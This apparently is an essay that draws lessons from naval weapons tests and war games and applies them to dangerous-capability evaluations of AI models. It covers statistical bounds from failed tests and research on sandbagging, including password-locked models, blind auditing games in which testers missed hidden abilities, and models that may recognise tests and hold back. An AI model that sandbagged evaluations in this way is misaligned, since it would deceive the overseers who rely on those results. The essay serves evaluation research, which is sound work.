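The war supported parts of both positions. Johnson wrote in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* that high-flying level bombers had proved unable to hit warships under way, but dive bombers, torpedo planes and kamikazes sank many. Mitchell had proposed attacking one of the target ships with live torpedoes, but the planners refused because they wanted data on bombs, so the trials left out the aerial weapon that proved most dangerous to battleships. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and battlecruiser *Repulse*, mainly with torpedoes, while both ships were moving and shooting back.

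Another easy test reassured a later board. Time's *Direct Hits* reported that anti-aircraft guns had hit cloth targets towed at 4,500 feet in 75% of trials. But these targets did not dodge, and Johnson recalled other prewar tests in which the guns had little success against high-flying aircraft.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

Johnson believed a live torpedo attack in 1921 might have exposed the faults that plagued American torpedoes twenty years later. This is disputed in a bracketed note in the published text, because the later torpedoes had different warheads. Either way, the Navy had two more decades to test a live torpedo against a ship.

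The Mark 14 was the standard American submarine torpedo of the Second World War. According to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*, its secret exploder could set off the warhead when the torpedo struck a hull or when it passed through the magnetic field under the keel, where ships are most vulnerable.

In May 1926 the Navy fired two torpedoes fitted with an early magnetic exploder at a submarine hulk. One blew the hulk in two and the other passed beneath it without exploding. These were the only live shots with a magnetic exploder before the war, according to World War II Database's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*. One success in two shots is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

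Cox's account of the torpedoes, published as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3*, describes what the Navy did instead. Testers fitted practice heads, with a camera pointing upwards in place of the magnetic sensor. The torpedoes passed under the target, as they were supposed to, so the testers recorded a success. (The Japanese fired live torpedoes at target ships extensively.)

The Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet too deep. The Destroyer History Foundation traces this to the depth recorder, which worked by water pressure and sat just behind the curved nose of the practice head, where the flow of water lowers the pressure. The recorder therefore showed depths that were too shallow, and engineers used those readings to calibrate the torpedo. More practice shots would have repeated the mistake, because the torpedo and the instrument that checked it shared the same error. Firing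 the torpedo through a net would have exposed the error, since the hole would have shown its true depth.

The exploder had separate faults. Its designers had tested the magnetic part only in northern latitudes, where the earth's magnetic field differs from the field in much of the Pacific. The contact part's firing pin tended to jam when a torpedo struck a hull squarely, which was the best kind of hit.

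These faults hid one another. A captain who saw no explosion could blame his aim, the depth or the exploder. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood proved the depth error in mid-1942 by having his submarines fire into nets. Once crews corrected the depth, they could see that the magnetic exploder was failing, and once they switched that off, they found that direct hits failed too. According to NavWeaps, the Navy acknowledged the depth error in August 1942, ordered the magnetic exploder switched off in June 1943 and corrected the contact exploder that September, 21 months after Pearl Harbor.

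### War games at Newport and exercises at sea

The same navy ran some of the most useful war games on record. At the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, officers took opposite sides and manoeuvred model fleets under detailed rules for speed, scouting and damage. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017) examines all the surviving interwar games of the senior course and treats them as the Navy's laboratory.

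The college was working out how to use aircraft carriers before the Navy had any large ones. Its 1923 rules assumed that two 100-pound bombs would wreck a carrier's flight deck and that aircraft could land only every two minutes. In a game early in 1924, an American fleet had to bring a supply convoy to the Philippines. The players were probably not pilots, and the Japanese side had planned mainly for a night torpedo attack, but both commanders soon made the enemy's carrier their chief target. The American side aimed 66 bombs at the Japanese carrier, hit it with eight and won control of the air, but lost 17 fighters that ran out of fuel while waiting to land.

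Captain Joseph Reeves almost certainly commanded the American aircraft in that game. In 1925 he took charge of the aircraft on the *Langley*, the Navy's small experimental carrier, which then operated eight planes. Crews had been moving each plane below deck before the next could land. Reeves had them push it forward on the deck instead, behind a wire barrier that protected it from the next plane to land. By August 1926 the *Langley* could land a plane every 90 seconds, and by 1930 it carried 24. Other navies did not copy the method before the war, and at Midway in 1942 three American carriers had about as many aircraft as four Japanese carriers.

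The Navy also held 21 Fleet Problems, large exercises with real ships, between 1923 and 1940. *To Train the Fleet for War* (Nofi, 2010) describes each one in detail. The exercises gave a better idea of what crews and machines could do, and the college used their results to revise its rules. But they were short and expensive, organisers had to make sure the fleets met, and commanders could not risk dangerous night attacks. The Japanese could also listen to the radio traffic.

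In the best-known episode, a January 1929 exercise, one fleet attacked the Panama Canal and another defended it. The new carrier *Saratoga* left the attacking battleships, circled far to the south with one cruiser as escort, and launched about 70 aircraft before dawn. The aircraft "destroyed" locks and airfields at the canal. Later that day the defenders "sank" the *Saratoga* three times. Officers could learn from the exercise that carriers were able to strike on their own, far from the battleships, and that they were easy to sink. Both lessons proved correct in 1942, when American and Japanese forces sank a total of ten of each other's carriers.

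War games changed what officers thought carriers were for. At first they expected carriers mainly to scout and to direct the battleships' gunfire. The games repeatedly suggested that carriers would fight each other first, that their flight decks would not last long and that both sides would lose aircraft very quickly. Friedman connects these results with flight decks that crews could repair at sea and with programmes to train large numbers of pilots. He thinks officers' experience was probably a better guide than the games to familiar ships and guns, but not to aircraft, which were new and changing quickly. Games may therefore have helped to offset the preference for proven weapons that Mahnken found in intelligence work.

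The clearest effect on policy came from a game in 1933. The American war plan called for the fleet to steam straight to Manila. In the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), Friedman explained that the American side won its battle, as usual, but most of its battleships had underwater damage and no dry dock within reach. The Japanese ships could go home for repairs. Captain van Auken, who evaluated the games, pointed out that the Americans would then lose the war. His account went to the Chief of Naval Operations, who changed the plan to a step-by-step advance that seized bases on the way.

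Friedman's larger claim, that gaming made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to victory, is harder to establish. He compares the American navy with the British and Japanese navies, which gamed differently and adapted less well, but the navies also differed in other ways, such as the Royal Navy having to compete with the air force for aircraft. Reeves also left no record of what he had learned from the games. The 1933 case is stronger because the evaluation reached the man who then changed the plan.

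### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002 the US military ran a three-week, $250 million exercise with more than 13,500 personnel. The exercise was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly with better information and coordination, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The scenario was a 2007 war in the Persian Gulf between an American force, Blue, and a regional commander, Red, played by retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper.

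Blue relied on intercepting communications, so Van Riper, who commanded Red, sent sensitive orders by courier and had airfields signal take-offs with lights. When Blue issued an ultimatum and moved ships into the Gulf, he struck first with aircraft, missiles and boats. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) recounts that Red launched attacks from commercial ships and defeated the battle group in ten minutes. Blue's analysts had noted signs that Red was training for such a simultaneous strike.

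Van Riper described what followed in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience judged that Blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships. The officials running the exercise counted only four ships destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, because they needed enough ships to continue. They also found that a software fault had kept Blue's defences from stopping missiles launched from aircraft. When the retired officer excluded all hits by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one cruiser.

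From July 29 the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's forces. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and troops on two of the four islands had to surrender because Blue did not have enough force to attack all four. Blue could not find Red's commander through surveillance, so exercise officials scripted his location each day until his planned death on August 9.

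There was a reasonable case for restarting the exercise, since thousands of people had gathered to practise, live parachute drops were scheduled, and stopping after the first battle would have left little time for training. But commanders also treated the scripted part as evidence. Joint Forces Command called the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". An Air Force general said that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*.

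Van Riper had a stake in the argument because he had commanded the side the officials overruled, but his report quotes their messages at length. The 2003 invasion of Iraq did not test his opening strike, because Iraq had almost no navy. The exercise does show how much of Blue's success depended on the script.

Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors of one planned type than could have existed in 2007. An Army exercise that Crane watched at Carlisle Barracks, Pennsylvania, in the early 2000s relied even more on planned equipment. American troops were in great danger until units with Future Combat Systems, a planned family of networked vehicles and sensors, arrived and saved them. The organisers had assumed that the equipment would do everything its contractors and managers promised. The Army was already reorganising around it, and Crane says the exercise was meant to justify the reorganisation.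 The programme never delivered those abilities and was cancelled in 2009.

Players at the Naval War College in Newport used imaginary equipment too, including cruisers with flight decks that the Navy never built. But from 1926 the college based its aircraft rules on the performance of existing American types, applied the same figures to the enemy's aircraft, and lowered its estimates of bombing accuracy as evidence came in. The Army's organisers, by contrast, wrote the answer they wanted into the rules, so playing the game could not show that answer to be wrong.

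### Features of the revealing tests

| Test | Opponent | Conditions | Repetition | Who judged | Effect on plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ostfriesland*, 1921 | None | Anchored, empty, undefended | One battleship | A board from both services | Small |
| Mark 14 before 1942 | None | Practice heads, no live warhead | Many shots, same error | The Navy's own torpedo establishment | None |
| Newport games | Free | Simulated, with rules updated from the fleet | Every year | College staff | Large until about 1934 |
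| Fleet Problems | Free within limits | Real ships, no live fire | 21 exercises | Naval umpires | Large |
| Millennium Challenge | Free until July 29 | Mixed, some future weapons | One restart, then a script | Officials running the exercise | Disputed |

Newport performed best, though five cases cannot show which feature mattered most. The opponent's freedom to act is the easiest feature to defend, because only an opponent who wants to win will look for weaknesses the planners missed. Friedman contrasts Newport with Japan's preparations for Midway, in which officers played through their own plan and asked what might go wrong. Japanese officers recalled after the war that an umpire had ruled two of their carriers sunk, and that a senior admiral had reduced the loss to one and later put that carrier back in play.

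Newport's umpires belonged to the Navy, so they were not strictly independent, but they were not responsible for the war plan or for building the ships. The makers of the Mark 14 torpedo, however, judged their own weapon. AI developers who test their own models are closer to the torpedo makers' position, which is a reason to want outside testers with enough access to choose the test conditions themselves.

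Repeating a trial or game helps only if something changes between attempts. The torpedo testers repeated one mistake, whereas the Naval War College brought in new players, scenarios and data every year. Good results must also reach someone who can act on them. After 1934 the college moved from the office of the Chief of Naval Operations into the Navy's school system and lost most of its influence, and the building programme of 1939–40 favoured battleships.

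### When games taught the wrong lesson

The Newport games also misled people. The college concluded from simulated fleet battles that cruisers did not need torpedoes. In the mid-1930s Rear Admiral Thomas Hart objected that every other navy's cruisers had them, and that cruisers might have to fight alone or in small groups long before any great battle. American heavy cruisers went to war without torpedoes and met Japanese cruisers that had them in exactly such fights. (Given how American torpedoes performed in 1942, they may not have missed much.)

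Some errors came from the rules. Admiral William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, used game data to attack the 1922 naval treaty, but according to Friedman he had greatly overrated the power of British guns. An ordnance officer later complained that players were relying on details of enemy ships that nobody knew. The Japanese Type 93 torpedo could have surprised players at Newport only if someone had first written a torpedo that good into the rules. Players also had far more time to think than a captain in a night battle.

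Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the war that the war games had at some time anticipated nearly everything in the Pacific except the kamikazes. This is weaker praise than it sounds, because players were likely to encounter most situations over twenty years of games, and a planner in 1935 could not have known which ones would matter.

The best answer to the objection is that further games could correct a false lesson. In the 1920s, games persuaded the college that the fleet needed as many aircraft as possible, and the Navy designed the *Ranger*, a small, slower carrier without armour, to carry them cheaply. By 1930, more games had led the college to argue against another small carrier, and the Navy built the larger *Yorktown* class instead. The *Ranger* never fought the Japanese, while the *Yorktown* and its sister ship *Enterprise* fought at Midway.

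Playing more games could not make up for what the scenarios left out. Friedman finds no game with a large submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, probably because the college assumed that Britain and other powerful neutrals would limit how the United States could fight. In the war, American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost, even though their main torpedo, the Mark 14, was faulty for most of the first two years.

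## What a failed test can rule out

An AI model that fails every task in a dangerous-capability evaluation may still have the dangerous capability. Whether its developer can rule that out depends on how many times the testers tried, how they tried and what they were looking for.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify two premises behind the conclusion. One is that a model probably cannot cause harm with an ability it does not show in testing. The other is that testers will see precursors of a dangerous ability before it arrives. Barnett and Thiergart think developers have not justified either premise. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

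Their objection to the first premise is that a success is more informative than a failure. A model that breaks into a server in a test can break into similar servers, so a success sets a lower bound on ability. A failure might mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers used poor prompts, the wrong tools or too little further training, and nobody has a principled way to tell which. For example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one type of memory error in a security benchmark. When another team put better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A model might also pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so even failing at every component of a task doesn't prove that it can't do the task.

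The second premise can fail in two ways. The dangerous capability may follow the precursor so closely that a model gains both between one evaluation and the next. Or the two may arrive together, for instance because the same improvement in training produced both. Only the record of past forecasts can show how often either happens.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on ability, however thorough they are, as long as testers judge ability from behaviour. This is true of ability in general, but too broad a claim for narrower questions. If testers can say exactly what they repeated, they can use a standard statistical method to put an upper bound on the rate of an outcome that never occurred in their trials.

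### Three hundred failures

Suppose a model makes 300 independent attempts to break into a server and fails every time. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than this bound, 300 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

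A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at roughly 3/n after n tries without a success. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

A bound of 1% does not rule out a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Such a model has a 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, chance of failing 300 times in a row, so it would usually look harmless. In 10,000 tries, it would succeed ten times on average and almost certainly at least once.

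An upper bound of 1% on a model's success rate is more reassuring when failed attempts are expensive. It is hardly reassuring about attacks on a server, because an attacker who can practise on a copy for a few cents a try needs only one success and will know at once when it comes. The same bound is fairly reassuring about torpedo design, since a navy whose AI model designs a working torpedo once in 1,000 attempts would have to build and fire a great many bad ones.

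The table shows how fast the problem grows. Its last column follows *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* by Kaur (2026), who works in a security company's research lab.

| True success rate per try | Chance of no success in 300 tries | Expected successes in 10,000 tries | Tries needed to cut the chance of a false pass to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 10 | About 3,000 |
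| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 1 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 0.1 | About 300,000 |

Kaur thinks clean results have some value. If a benchmark of 520 prompts produces no harmful answers, the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall by a factor of only 1.3. Most public benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but far too small to test for rare ones.

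All these figures depend on the tries being independent, which they seldom are. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording. If the 300 tries came from 12 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template had a modest correlation of 0.1, the usual correction would divide 300 by 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent tries and raises the upper bound from 1% to roughly 3.4%. With perfect correlation within each template, the 300 tries would be equivalent to only 12. The Mark 14 torpedo tests were close to that extreme, because every practice shot relied on a depth recorder with the same error. Kaur would count a hundred messages from an expert to a model as one try if the expert chose each message based on the last reply.

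Testers also usually know something about a model before they test it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends building existing knowledge into the estimate, and warns that a deliberately cautious bound may backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model cannot do a task at all and that it succeeds once in 1,000 tries. After 300 failures, the probability that the model has the ability drops only from 50% to 43%. After 3,000 failures, it is about 5%. Prior knowledge can also give testers reason to doubt a clean result. If last year's model succeeded once in 50 tries, and this year's is better at everything else, the testers should probably check their test setup after 300 failures.

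### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Nobody can run a billion tries before a release, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate from far fewer tries how often rare events occur. Most of this work so far studies whether a model gives a harmful answer it was trained to refuse. This is a tendency rather than an ability, but the same statistics apply to both.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that testing a model only once per request can miss many of the requests it would sometimes comply with. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. The figure for another model, Phi-4, rose from 1% to 27%.

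In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures before they happened. For each request in a small test set, they measured the probability that it would draw out a particular harmful answer. This shows how likely a request is to work even if it never has. They then used a result from extreme value theory to extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities and estimate the highest one in a much larger set.

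To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose the worst request in 100 works once in 10⁴ tries, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of requests grows tenfold. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, to 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would then work about once in 50 tries, although no request in the test set worked more than once in 1,000.

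Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their settings. The method overestimated the danger more often than it underestimated it, with underestimates in 34% of forecasts. A simpler method underestimated the danger in 72%.

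These are good results for so small a sample, though a factor of ten is a wide margin. The forecasts also depend on future requests resembling the test requests, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. And they cover further use of the same model, so they don't address Barnett and Thiergart's worry about what the next model will be able to do.

Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered version and corrected for the change. If the altered version gives some answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a hundredth. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an exact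 figure for one request is a poor guide to the figure for another.

In both projects the researchers first had to describe the harmful answer, either as a key phrase or as a program that recognises it. Their methods can measure how rare a known danger is but cannot find a danger that nobody has described.

### Kinds that nobody has seen

While working on Enigma at Bletchley Park, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often something entirely new will appear. Good published it in 1953.

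Suppose testers record 200 findings in open-ended testing of a model. The findings fall into 40 kinds of ability, 12 of which have turned up only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. To see why, suppose one of the 200 findings, picked at random, had come last. Its kind would have been new at that point only if no other finding shared it, which is true of 12 of the 200. If the next finding is like the earlier ones, it has about the same chance of being of a new kind.

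Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to software testing, treating each program behaviour as a biologist would treat a species. Security researchers often test software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, but they had no sound way to interpret a week of testing that found no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that when no error has appeared, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. This makes sense because a first error would itself be a new behaviour. Böhme ran a popular testing tool on six programs for a total of about eight months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more testing.

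The estimate assumes that the findings, including the next one, are independent draws from the same source. Human testers break this assumption when they get bored with what they have already found and look for something new, which makes new kinds of finding seem more common than they are. The tool in Böhme's study also favoured novelty, and the estimates still held, but only for behaviour the tool could reach. If all the testers are programmers, the 6% applies to what programmers will find next, not to what a naval officer would find with the same model.

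Two hundred findings is also a small sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a general bound on the missing mass, the total probability of all the unseen kinds. At this sample size, the bound guarantees only that the missing mass will be at most 12 percentage points above its average in at least 95% of samples.

The estimate also depends on how the testers sort their findings. If they grouped the 12 single findings into six pairs, no kind would have appeared only once, and the estimate would drop to zero even though the model had not changed.

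The estimate's worst limitation for detecting a decisive advantage is that it measures the frequency of what was missed, not its severity. The missing 6% could be one kind of ability or a thousand. It could consist of writing verse in obscure metres, or include breaking a cipher that every navy uses. An ability that turns up once in 10,000 findings could matter more than all the others combined.

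### How quickly testers notice a danger

Good-Turing sorts abilities into kinds without ranking them. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) instead rank all dangers on a single scale, y, and work out how quickly testers would notice that AI had crossed a threshold on it.

In their framework, the best current AI system has a true level of danger, which testers cannot see. Their estimate of it is the highest level at which any test detects danger. The framework assumes no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. A sensitivity function, r(y), describes how good the tests are at each level y. If the system has crossed a given threshold, the chance that the tests have missed it is e^(−R), where R is the integral of r(y) from the threshold up to the system's true level. The greater the total sensitivity of the tests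 over that range, the smaller the chance of a miss.

If a system has reached 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, then R is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is about 8%. If nobody had time to build good tests for levels above 6, and sensitivity there is only 0.1, R falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. These figures fit Bova and colleagues' results for their weaker test programme, which were just under 10% and 40%. When they moved the threshold up into the thinly tested region, the chance of a miss rose above 80%.

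Even when testers notice that a system has crossed the threshold, they may notice late. If the system gains one unit of danger per period, testers with even coverage notice the crossing 1.5 periods late on average, and those with tests four times as sensitive notice it half a period late. Putting the good tests only at the upper end adds about one period to the delay, because the system passes the threshold almost unobserved and keeps improving until it reaches the levels the tests cover.

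A programme that starts building tests late has to spend more in less time to reach the same chance of detection. It also has fewer past results to show how fast the danger is rising, so its new tests are more likely to target the wrong level of danger. Bova and colleagues also simulated developers who cut their spending on new tests as competition grew. The estimates tracked the danger well at first but fell far behind just past the threshold, when people might already have learned to trust them. The recommendation is to divide a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests well above it.

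The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by two testing groups, Apollo Research and METR, and concluded that the sensitivity function was hard to infer from them. The qualitative results probably still hold, since they follow from having good tests in some places and poor ones in others.

The single scale is a more serious limitation because it leaves out unlisted capabilities. On one scale, a gap in testing only delays detection, since a system that keeps improving will eventually reach a level that the tests cover. Suppose there are two scales, one for cyberattack and one for finding submarines, and the developer tests only the first. Sensitivity on the submarine scale is zero at every level, so R is zero and the chance of a miss is e⁰, or 100%. It stays at 100% however far the system goes past the threshold and however much the developer spends on cyber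 tests.

Measuring danger on one scale would be a fair simplification if all dangerous abilities rose together, because a high score on cyberattack would then also be a warning about threats to submarines. General training often does improve many abilities at once. But a navy would learn from such a warning only that something might have changed, which is not enough to show that it should move its submarines. Building the scale also requires someone to rank the dangers by severity, and that ranking can be wrong. American naval officers in the 1930s, for example, would probably have ranked battleship guns above night torpedo drill. Bova and colleagues list an extension to several measures of danger as an open question.

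### What testers can bound

A developer can defend a claim such as, with 95% confidence, the model succeeds less than 1% of the time on tasks drawn from a specified set, with specified tools, prompts and computing per try. The bound holds only under those conditions. Three hundred failed tries of ten minutes each don't limit how often the model might succeed if given a day, and the bound no longer applies after further training.

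The set of tasks matters just as much. Kaur gives a short proof that failures on one set place no limit on success elsewhere, unless the tester has reason to think the two sets are alike. The model might succeed only in situations that testers almost never sample but users meet every day, in which case adding more tasks of the same sort would not help.

Medicine has a similar rule for drugs that appear to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were before calculating anything. For AI models, Kaur recommends answering this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. Suppose a team draws out the ability in nine of ten attempts on dangerous models and reports it, rightly or wrongly, in one of ten attempts on acceptable ones. A single failure to find the ability then cuts the odds that a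 new model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the team reports the ability almost as often in acceptable models, say 85% of the time, a failure cuts the odds by only a third.

This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart, because it shows that a failed test can be strong evidence. But it requires a model that already has the ability. If no model has yet shown an ability, there is no positive control, and testers cannot know whether their methods would have found it. Barnett and Thiergart make the related point that developers cannot train a model to reveal an ability if there are no examples of it to train on. A control also misleads if the new model recognises the test and holds back while the reference model does not.

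What a failed test can rule out also depends on who will use the model. For misuse by people, testers only need to get more out of the model than those people could, not find everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outdo amateurs, especially if only the testers have a version of the model that does not refuse. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model. They also doubt that testers can match a state, which has money and specialists and whose best methods are secret. A failed test is therefore better evidence about what amateurs could do with a model than about what a state could do with it, although a state is the user most likely to turn an AI model into a decisive advantage.

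## Experiments on drawing out abilities a model already has

A positive control requires a model that is known to have the ability being tested. Researchers can make one by training a capable model to hide part of what it can do. They can then test it as an outsider would and measure how much of its known ability the test misses. Models sometimes fail to show an ability without being trained to hide it, as when Claude initially refused to attempt a problem about the AES cipher, but researchers know of too few such cases to study them systematically.

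### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) wrote good code with the password, but without it wrote code like that of Pythia-1B, which has about a seventh as many parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the models' full ability without the password in programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

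They first defined a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well, where a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, asking a model to act as a professional French translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.

Further training on good examples brought the models close to their performance with the password on every task except explaining mistakes in code. When the task called for a long answer, training repeatedly on one good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others, even when each had its own password.

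Recovery was much worse with poor examples from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often answers wrongly. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their true ability, and more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no examples. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model already produces, and the locked model produced few.

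These recovery rates are probably optimistic. The researchers trained each model to do the task especially well before hiding the ability, so it may have been easier to recover than a naturally hidden ability would be. They also added the lock late in training, and in an experiment with tiny models, locks present from the start took two to four times as many examples to undo.

### Prompting compared with training

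In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic repeated the exercise with testers who did not know which models were hiding abilities. They gave the testers five models. Two of them, both built from Llama-3.3-70B, had hidden abilities. One underperformed on many tasks, and the other only on hacking puzzles.

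The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were confident that only one model was fit for release, and it was the one with the most hidden abilities. Prompting misled them because it often raised the scores of ordinary models as much as those of models with hidden abilities. Even irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, could do this.

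The testers then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and their score rose to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer from a stronger model fully restored the performance of the model that underperformed broadly. The testers ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles, but a later analysis found that it would have exposed the second model too. Training that model on other tasks did not improve its hacking. In the 2024 experiments, training a model on one locked subject had also unlocked others, but training it on a subject that the researchers had never locked had little effect on the locked ones.

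A rise in score after training does not prove that a model was hiding anything. Training on one correct answer raised the second model's hacking score by about 36 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. One of the ordinary models gained 10 points on hard science questions. This makes it hard to catch a model underperforming, but it matters less to a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could become, because anyone able to train the model could get the same improvement.

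*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares methods for drawing out two kinds of hidden ability in Mistral models. Some models had password locks, and others were "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted the internal activity the ability depended on. "Base" models have learned only to continue text, while "instruct" models have also learned to follow requests. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

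| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Further training, small added component | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Further training, whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| The study's new method | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

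No method was best in every case. Writing the start of the answer, which takes almost no effort, came within about a point of the best result for three of the models but was the worst of the five methods for the fourth. Putting five examples in the prompt worked well against password locks, but on the circuit-broken base model it gave less than half the accuracy of training.

Further training did badly on the password-locked models, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results. The locks may have been stronger or the training examples less suitable. Results also varied widely between runs. Five runs of whole-model training on the password-locked base model averaged 28%, with a spread of 17 points either way, so a single run could have been misleading. The safest practice is to try several methods, run each more than once, and treat the highest score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

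### Budget, tools and repeated attempts

Unlocking experiments measure whether testers can recover the abilities a good prompt would have shown. The same model could often do considerably more with a bigger budget or better tools, which these experiments do not measure.

In October 2026, Induction Labs published FrontierML, a benchmark that tests models at different budgets. It consists of 21 long tasks, and each model gets 12 hours and a fixed sum to spend on computing and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with a $10 budget, 52.4 with $50, and 58.8 with $200. The score rose about three points for each doubling of the budget, and this rate was no lower between $50 and $200 than between $10 and $50. If the rate continued, which nobody has shown, a $2,000 budget would bring the score to about 69.

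Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, gained much less, rising from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200. The $10 test therefore understated both the better model's ability and the gap between the two models, which was 20 points at $10 and 29 points at $200.

The benefit of spending also depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs and worked out what each would have achieved under a lower spending limit, which avoids comparing a lucky run with an unlucky one. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with spending, though unevenly. On a second benchmark, in which models investigate an attack by searching a company's records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some rivals. Extra spending often went to more searches after the model had missed the crucial detail. Spending probably helps most when a model can tell that it has failed and try something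 else, as it can when a hacking attempt doesn't work.

Tools and supporting software can matter as much as money, as the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's exploits from 5% to 71% showed. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on some tasks, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did. This is not a general rule, since on FrontierML, Claude Opus 5.5 with $10 easily beat Kimi K3.1 Pro with $200.

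Repeated attempts also help. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent tries has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20.

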